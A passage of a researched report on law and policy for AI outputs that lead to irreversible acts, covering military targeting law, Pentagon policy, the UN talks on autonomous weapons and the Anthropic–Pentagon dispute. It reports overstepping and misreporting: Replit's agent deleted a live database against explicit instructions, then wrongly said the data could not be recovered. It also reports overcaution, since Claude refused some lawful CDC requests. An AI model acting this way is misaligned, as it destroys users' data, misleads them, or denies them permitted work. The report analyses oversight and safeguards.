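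The AI Act covers reversibility in two other places. When the European Commission decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list, it must consider how easily people could correct or reverse the result. For this purpose, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights doesn't count as easily reversible. Companies that test an unfinished high-risk system in real conditions, outside an officially supervised trial, must make sure that people can reverse and disregard its outputs.

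Reversibility affects which systems the Act regulates and how companies may test them. But the Act does not require a hospital that has bought an approved system to wait for a biopsy before removing a kidney. Negligence law may, because a court can ask whether a competent surgeon would have waited.

Much of the GDPR's protection also comes after the decision. A phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result. That explanation could help her get the contract, but an explanation would be much less useful to a patient after an irreversible act such as the removal of a kidney.

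### Deciding what is a lawful target

In war, most legal protection has to come before an attack, because the people it kills can't contest it. The main treaty rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but customary international law, which includes many of the same rules, also binds them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, has considered how it applies to decision support systems. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* combines the ICRC's observations with a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use AI outputs, and points out that a well-designed system could help them meet their duty to assess information from all available sources. But it argues that only people can make the legal judgements,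 and that relying solely on one system's output to decide whether something is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law. States don't have to accept the ICRC's interpretations, though military lawyers take them seriously.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. An AI output can help with the first part of that test, for example by identifying a vehicle as an army truck. But a correct identification doesn't make the truck a lawful target, because destroying it might achieve nothing if it is an abandoned wreck. A person still has to decide what military advantage the attack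 would offer at the time.

An attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian has to treat them as one. An attacker who is in doubt about whether an army is using a home or a school for military purposes has to presume that it isn't. In 2023 the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its manual on the law of war. Neither these rules nor the manual gives a percentage for how much doubt is too much.

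A commander can't decide on a 90% confidence score alone, because the score doesn't show what the alternatives are. The remaining 10% may make no legal difference if it is the chance that a building contains artillery shells rather than rockets, but the commander has to find out more if it is the chance that the building contains a family instead.

### Weighing the harm to civilians

Software can estimate how far a blast will reach and how many people are likely to be within that range. The rule of proportionality then requires the commander to weigh that harm against the military advantage. The ICRC holds that no technical indicator can replace this judgement.

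The numbers can also mislead a careful commander. Holland Michel argues that systems used for more complex tasks contain more assumptions, and the ICRC adds that these assumptions may leave out the real circumstances of some civilians, such as people with disabilities. Suppose software expects four people in a building because that was the usual number before the war, but sixty displaced people now sleep there. A commander could carefully weigh four deaths against the military advantage and still approve an attack that could kill sixty. To avoid this, the commander needs to know where the estimate of four came from.

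An armed force could also program the software to recommend any strike expected to kill fewer than a set number of civilians. This saves time by making one judgement in advance for a whole class of attacks, but the law requires a comparison for each attack. Three expected civilian deaths might be proportionate when the target is a missile about to be launched at a city, but excessive when it is a single guard.

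The ICRC gives an example of an output that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends hitting it with long-range artillery. The output includes no information about who else is nearby, so an officer who sees only that line can approve or reject the recommendation but can't weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

### Checking, waiting and calling off an attack

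People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must give an effective advance warning unless circumstances don't permit it. States generally understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible at the time, considering both humanitarian and military needs.

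This comes close to the value of waiting. If a drone is available and a suspected arms depot will probably still be there in two days, the commander can feasibly watch it and will struggle to justify an immediate strike on a model's label. Waiting two days is not feasible if the building is about to be used to launch missiles. The ICRC notes that American military guidance has recognised "tactical patience", or slowing down an operation, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. The law requires commanders to consider what they could still learn, though it doesn't require a calculation.

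AI can make more precautions feasible. If an armed force's software can compare a target's coordinates with public maps in seconds, the force can hardly claim that it had no time to do so. But AI can also leave officers too little time for precautions by producing more target nominations than they can investigate. Human Rights Watch doesn't accept lack of time as an excuse when the armed force chose the pace. The ICRC wants armed forces to preserve enough time for deliberation and to design systems so that users can check an output against another source.

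A court would judge a mistake by what the attacker could have known. In *Galić*, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test is similar to the standard for appropriate reliance.

Even after approval, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Suppose a commander approves a strike at 9:00 for 9:40, and an image taken at 9:20 shows patients arriving at the building. Software could spot them and send an alert, but the alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the attack and who understands that the commander approved a strike on a building with no patients in it.

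The law is less clear if the software has processed the new image but nobody has looked at its warning, because the mistake may not have become "apparent" to any person. But attackers also have a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and an armed force that sends such warnings to an inbox nobody reads would probably have trouble showing that it took that care.

Autonomous weapons make cancellation harder. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. If the operator can't contact the weapon after launch, they can't prevent a mistake from then on. They would have to take precautions before launch, perhaps by limiting the weapon to a small area and a short time in which civilians are unlikely to appear.

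### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by Article 36 but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. For a system that uses AI, the developer can supply test results, error rates and a description of the test conditions. Lawyers then have to judge whether armed forces could use the system lawfully, and with what limits.

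Older software followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input. The ICRC warns that systems based on machine learning are more likely to fail in ways that testers can't anticipate, and that some can continue to update during use. A review in June may therefore be out of date by September. Repeating the review after each major update would help, but the tests would still not represent every battlefield.

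There is some disagreement about whether Article 36 covers decision support. A targeting program can't injure anyone by itself, so a lawyer could argue that it is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare. Another could reply that an army that selects its targets with such a program has adopted a new method of warfare. This second argument seems more convincing for a program that nominates targets than for one that translates intercepted messages.

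Even a thorough review approves only the system's general use. It can't establish that tomorrow's target is an arms depot, so the commander still has to carry out all the other duties before the attack.

### What American policy on autonomous weapons covers

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, but most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

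The word "appropriate" leaves a lot to interpretation, and other countries use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO one of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how long an officer must spend on a target.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires designers to make the controls readily understandable to trained operators and to show clearly which actions the system will perform and which are left to people. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology. These safeguards must be consistent with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a more dangerous failure calls for stronger protection.

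The 2023 revision didn't change the basic approach. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy director, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Task & Purpose's *In first update in a decade, the Pentagon plans for AI’s increased*.

### Whether decision support falls through a gap

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find possible targets and point them out to an operator, but it excludes systems that aren't weapons. The directive therefore applies to a missile launcher whose own software points out a building, but not to a separate program on an analyst's computer that points out the same building, even if the analyst then sends the coordinates to the launcher's crew.

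Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this is a serious gap. They describe a system that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst chooses one target and asks for ways to attack it. When the target prepares to move, the system suggests a weapon that is already nearby but has a larger blast. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target will escape against the greater risk to civilians.

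People make every formal decision in this example, but the system has already selected the targets they see, the weapons they compare and the estimates they weigh. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems structure a decision before any human takes part. The Court of Justice had a similar concern in *SCHUFA*, where the lender made the formal decision but the score had largely determined it.

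The directive's concept of an unintended engagement has the same limitation. According to FAS, an American research organisation that described the original version, it means using force that harms people or objects the operators did not intend to target, or that causes unacceptable collateral damage. If a commander deliberately attacks a house because software has labelled it a depot, the weapon hits the building the commander chose. The mistake was in the reason for choosing it, which the definition doesn't clearly cover.

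Existing rules already apply to AI recommendations. Humanitarian law binds the commander whether a recommendation comes from software, an analyst or an informant. American procedures for choosing targets also predate modern AI. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on identifying and approving targets, which warns that careless target development can have negative strategic consequences. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), staff vet a target by assessing the accuracy of the intelligence behind it, and validate it by checking that an attack would comply with the commander's guidance and the law. Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish between AI that supports the process leading to a strike and AI that controls it.

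This reply shows that the law doesn't let anyone skip verification just because software recommended a target, but it is less convincing about the software itself. A manual that tells analysts to assess the intelligence doesn't tell developers how to test a model, what an analyst's screen must show or who must approve a major update. Directive 3000.09 addresses questions like these for weapons. General Pentagon policies on AI cover some of what the manual omits, but they are less specific about the use of force.

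Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend extending the directive to decision support. They propose naming one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI recommendations, requiring people to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, keeping records that investigators can audit, and making legal reviews mandatory. Reviewing every target would take the most work. If each target took two hours at each of three stages, 200 nominations a day would require 1,200 hours of work daily. An armed force would have to nominate fewer targets or hire many more analysts to keep the reviews from becoming a formality.

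A narrower change might be enough. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the Pentagon's definitions, while people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. For decision support, the directive could at least give a program that nominates targets the same treatment wherever it runs.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine and the Kelly bills

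In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried a report by Bloomberg, which reviewed the document. In the doctrine's description of current practice, a human in the loop initiates actions. In a new chapter about the future, the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

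For irreversible acts, it matters whether a person initiates the act or only monitors it. If an officer has to start an attack, being busy or unsure only delays it. If the officer only monitors, the attack goes ahead unless they notice a problem and stop it in time, so the same distraction could cause a wrongful death.

Still, a chapter about the future doesn't authorise anyone to use such systems now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. It also tells the military to avoid depending too heavily on AI outputs without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of the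 Bloomberg report. The revision also added material on reducing civilian harm.

The Pentagon hasn't released the document, although it isn't classified, so outsiders can't fully assess how these statements fit together. As of Bloomberg's report, the latest public edition was from 2018. The lack of access weakens the argument that existing doctrine covers decision support. The current doctrine may contain good safeguards, but people outside the military have to take that largely on trust.

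Congress could write stricter requirements into law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, who sits on the committee that oversees the armed forces, introduced two bills on military AI. One is called the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, and the other is the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act. According to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*, the bills aim to preserve human judgement and accountability and to protect military skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed by late November 2026, so they don't bind the Pentagon. Protecting skills could matter as much as requiring a signature, since reviewers who no longer practise the task themselves are less likely to notice the software's mistakes.

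### International talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This meant the experts could discuss what the rules might contain without deciding whether they would be binding.

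The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Delegations had trouble agreeing even on small words. In another automatic transcript, from the United Nations (2026), the chair says he removed one paragraph from the draft because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. The French delegate reminded the others that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one.

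The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years on an instrument. The experts will develop it and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* adds that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". According to the Swiss broadcaster it cites, most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one.

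Governments have therefore agreed to draft a text but not to be bound by it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't given a clear mandate to negotiate one, as 163 states had urged in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Even a binding protocol would apply only to countries that joined it.

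The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so they exclude most systems that recommend targets to a commander, even if the commander approves every recommendation. A ban on autonomous weapons might encourage armed forces to add a quick approval step so that a system no longer counted as autonomous. Whether this worked would depend on how the instrument defined human control. This would be harder to do if the definition looked at the machine's actual influence, as *SCHUFA* did.

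A political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 covers decision support and calls for training that reduces the risk of automation bias. But it isn't legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

### What the United States and China have said

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Trump spoke more generally of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd.

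Bessent's description leaves the scope unclear. His first statement covers all military decisions that AI makes, while the other two cover only major actions or operations. A strike on one suspected arms depot is a military decision, but it may not be a major operation. "Involved" is also a weak requirement. A general who orders a campaign is involved even if software then selects every target, and so is an officer who approves each target without reading the file.

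The understanding is so far a political statement that one side has described in an interview, and neither government has published an agreed text. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major action. Checking from outside would be very difficult, because an attack can look the same whether a person or a machine chose the target. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent had earlier met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, to create a dialogue for notifying each other of AI threats. Officials could use such a dialogue to work out definitions.

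An earlier statement was narrower but better documented. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House's wording and reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point. It concerns one identifiable decision, and "control" is stronger than "involved". But the statement, too, had no means of verification, and it wasn't clear whether further talks would follow.

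Even when humans control the final decision, a false warning can mislead them. If Petrov had reported the 1983 alarm as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have decided for themselves whether to launch, but they would have been acting on false information.

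## What organisations' own AI policies require

The law leaves much of decision support uncovered, so organisations' own rules often govern the step from an AI output to an irreversible act. A hospital or an armed force can decide what its staff may do with AI outputs, and the company that supplies the AI can set conditions, such as a ban on certain uses. These two sets of rules conflicted in the United States in 2026, when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's language model, Claude, for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow two uses.

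### What users and suppliers can enforce

An organisation that uses AI controls its own staff and equipment, so it can train people, decide who must approve an act, discipline anyone who skips a step, and set technical limits. A hospital that forbids surgeons to operate on the basis of an AI's scan label alone depends on them to obey. A booking system that rejects a kidney removal until someone attaches a biopsy report prevents a surgeon in a hurry from overlooking the rule.

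Suppliers have less influence over how customers act on outputs. A supplier can write limits into the contract, but may never learn that a customer has broken them. It can train the model to refuse some requests, but the model usually can't determine what an output is for. A planner who asks how far a barracks is from a school may want to protect the school or may only be choosing a weapon. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can also block requests or withdraw the service. Withdrawal stops harmless uses too, and it doesn't work on a copy the customer runs independently.

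*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) shows that an AI supplier may have little ability to enforce its own usage policy. Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to avoid certain behaviour, runs safeguards that can sometimes intervene in real time, and makes users accept a usage policy. The safeguard on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only records risk scores. Anthropic can't see those scores or the military's requests, and it can't alter or shut down a model once it is in use. The court therefore called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

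### Permission that depends on reversibility

An organisation can let staff use AI freely when the resulting action is easy to undo and restrict its use when the action is hard to undo. The table gives an invented example of such a policy.

| What follows from the output | Example | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Only a draft | Summarising a file | Free use |
| An act that staff can quickly undo | Sending a drone to look at a site | Allowed, with a record |
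| An act that is hard to undo | Deleting live data, stopping a benefit | One named person confirms it first |
| An act that nobody can undo | Amputating a leg, attacking a building | Two people approve it separately, using evidence other than the output, or the policy forbids it |

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a database. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) recommends that developers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based partly on whether it can change anything, whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake. The guide advises human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions until developers have more confidence in the agent. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's developer label it as read-only or destructive. Under the protocol,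 software shouldn't rely on these labels unless they come from a trusted source. Developers can ignore the OpenAI guide, and a label has no effect unless other software acts on it.

If an agent asks for confirmation too often, users may stop checking what they approve. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Those users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may well have been harmless. Suppose, though, that an agent makes 200 requests a day, two of them dangerous. If the policy required confirmation only for acts that are hard to undo, perhaps ten requests would remain, and the user could spend twenty times as long on each.

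The request also has to describe the consequences, because "Run this command?" gives users almost nothing to judge. They can see what a mistake would do if they are told, for example, that the command will delete 4,000 patient records and that the latest backup is from two in the morning.

Such policies can go wrong if they classify acts by name. Deleting a temporary file is trivial, but emailing someone's medical history can be irreversible. Several permitted steps can also add up to an act that would have needed approval. For example, an agent might change where a hospital stores its backups, then shorten how long they are kept the next day, leaving the hospital with nothing to restore. The organisation should therefore classify the whole task itself, rather than leave that to the agent whose errors the policy is meant to catch.

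A policy also needs an emergency route, because waiting for approval can cause irreversible harm too. A doctor whose patient probably has sepsis should be able to start antibiotics and record the reasons afterwards.

### Making an act easier to undo

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent replied that this was impossible, but he tried the restore function himself and it worked. Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

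Lemkin had given the agent a rule but, as far as the public account shows, nothing in the software enforced it. The agent could delete live data, so the data was protected only if the agent followed the rule. The agent's statement about recovery was also an AI output, and relying on it could have made a reversible loss permanent. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make restoring data easier, and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

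Separating the databases gives an agent a test environment, where it can work on a copy and a person can throw the result away. The copy has to resemble the live system closely enough to reveal mistakes. Working in a test environment also reduces the need for confirmations. Anthropic said that confining its coding agent to a restricted area cut permission requests by 84% in internal use.

Backups help when a mistake reaches the live system, but they can't recall records that an agent has already sent to a stranger. They restore data only as it was at the last backup, and they are no use if the agent can delete them too. They also need testing. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted live data, and the company discovered that several of its backup methods had not been working. It lost about six hours of data.

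A delay before an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it. Amazon's cloud service makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes an encryption key, because deleting the key makes any data locked with it permanently unreadable. A benefits office could similarly notify a claimant two weeks before stopping a payment. The delay is useful only if someone who can recognise a mistake hears about the decision in time.

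Staged execution means acting on a few cases first and checking the results. It works well against common faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose an agent has to update 10,000 patient records and staff check the first 100. If a fault affects 5% of the records, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of those 100 will have it. If the fault affects one record in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%.

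These methods change how good an output needs to be. In the arms depot example, when the commander couldn't wait, reducing the loss caused by a mistake from 600 to 50 lowered the probability needed to act from 86% to 33%. A software company can often reduce losses this much with backups and test copies. An armed force has fewer options because deaths can't be reversed. It can leave time between approval and launch, choose a weapon that its crew can divert in flight, or attack one site of a certain type and examine it before attacking the others, though this last option doesn't prevent a mistake about the first site.

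### What military AI policies require

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A May 2021 memorandum from the deputy defense secretary set out six tenets for putting them into practice, covering governance, users' trust in the systems, development and purchasing, system requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, a 2022 plan turned these tenets into 64 lines of effort and left much of the work to individual parts of the department.

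Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, called the Pentagon's 2021 document "a memo" rather than a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The department had signalled that staff should implement the tenets, but a project team that falls short of them hasn't necessarily broken a rule.

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that puts speed first. According to GAO, the strategy changes what "Responsible AI" means and calls for models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that Hegseth also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. This instruction is much easier to enforce than a general tenet because anyone with access to a contract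 can check whether it includes the clause.

Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is more demanding about process. Its first part, a directive, requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer the most serious ones to higher levels for approval. This resembles graded permission, but it applies mainly to projects and their uses rather than to each output.

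NATO's members agreed on six principles for using AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Deactivating a faulty targeting system can prevent further harm, but it cannot reverse deaths the system has already contributed to.

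| Policy | What it asks for | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon tenets, 2021 | Oversight, testing, monitoring and trained staff | Guidance that the department expects its staff to implement |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | Faster adoption and an "any lawful use" clause in contracts | An order to officials, including those who buy AI |
| JSP 936, Part 1, 2024 | Named senior officers, risk assessment and approval of serious risks | Mandatory within British defence, but not a law |
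| NATO principles, 2021 | Six principles for developing and using AI | A political commitment by member governments |

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also binds its staff, but it covers weapons and leaves out most decision-support systems that are separate from them. None of the four policies in the table sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time for checking a target. An officer who spent 20 seconds checking each name could satisfy a general commitment to human responsibility on paper.

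### What auditors found at the Pentagon

On 14 October 2026 GAO published its review of how the Pentagon was carrying out its responsible AI policy. It surveyed ten officials, each about one AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ reports the main answers:

- six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment
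- four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets
- three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment

The six who reported risks may be the least worrying, because a team that has found risks can try to reduce them. A team that reports none may have a safe system or may not have looked. The answers about monitoring are more troubling, because users of an unmonitored system may go on trusting an error rate that is no longer correct.

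Ten projects are a very small sample of the 378 AI uses that Pentagon officials had counted by February 2026. In a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 74%, but GAO didn't choose the projects at random, so even that range doesn't strictly apply. The officials were describing their own work, and some projects were at an early stage. Most reported at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

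The staffing findings don't depend on the survey. The division that supports responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being reorganised. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April. A council where parts of the department discuss problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, four of the ten components surveyed had difficulties that more collaboration could have eased.

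GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter defining its duties and meeting schedule, and that it address the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". That could be right for software that drafts reports, but it is much less convincing for software that nominates targets, because a flaw there can kill someone and adopting the system a month later may do very little harm.

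### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's conditions for them were looser than its commercial terms and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The conditions always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

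Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company set the limit on weapons mainly because it believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the military, not a company, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

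The Pentagon's reasons concerned control. Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an active operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it.

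Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, and Amodei publicly refused the day before. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had traditionally used for foreign adversaries. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He later based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

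### How the two courts ruled

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic didn't fit that description. The government's conduct also seemed inconsistent with fear of sabotage. Days before announcing the designation, Hegseth had proposed applying the Defense Production Act to Anthropic, which would have meant that the company was essential to national security. He formally made the designation on 3 March, and the next day Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

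On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users, and that the dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The majority held that such training counts as manipulation even without a bad motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

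Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat.

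The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different laws, but the courts also emphasised different facts. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic couldn't access a deployed model, and that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

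Both courts' views of the facts have some support. Training can make a model refuse lawful work. A commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem, and testing is unlikely to reveal every such refusal. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" at the hearing in May. If the model is unpredictable, that supports both the Pentagon's worry that Claude might fail during an operation and Anthropic's view that Claude shouldn't control a weapon by itself.

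Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats (2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until a court or the Pentagon changes the designation, contractors can't use Anthropic's products in the defence work it covers.

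### What other suppliers have accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The wording OpenAI published allows use for all lawful purposes, but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The company said it would keep its own safeguards and run the models only in the cloud, and that the terms referred to laws and policies as they stood at the time. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was describing a competitor, so his opinion isn't independent evidence.

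The clause on weapons may add little, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Anthropic's limit would have applied to lethal autonomous warfare whether or not the Pentagon's rules permitted it.

In April 2026, Google reportedly agreed to let its AI be used for "any lawful government purpose". According to press accounts, the contract says the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight. The same accounts say Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The contract therefore leaves "appropriate" undefined and gives Google little power to enforce the wording.

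### Whether a supplier should limit lawful decisions

Some limits are well justified because the supplier knows something the customer doesn't. An armed force knows more about the target and the enemy, but the developer has seen in thousands of tests how its model fails. The developer may therefore warn that the model can't yet be trusted to select and attack targets alone, much as a drug company might warn doctors not to give a medicine to children. A promise to use the model lawfully doesn't settle whether relying on it is appropriate, because an attack can be lawful even if the system that chose the target was poorly suited to the task.

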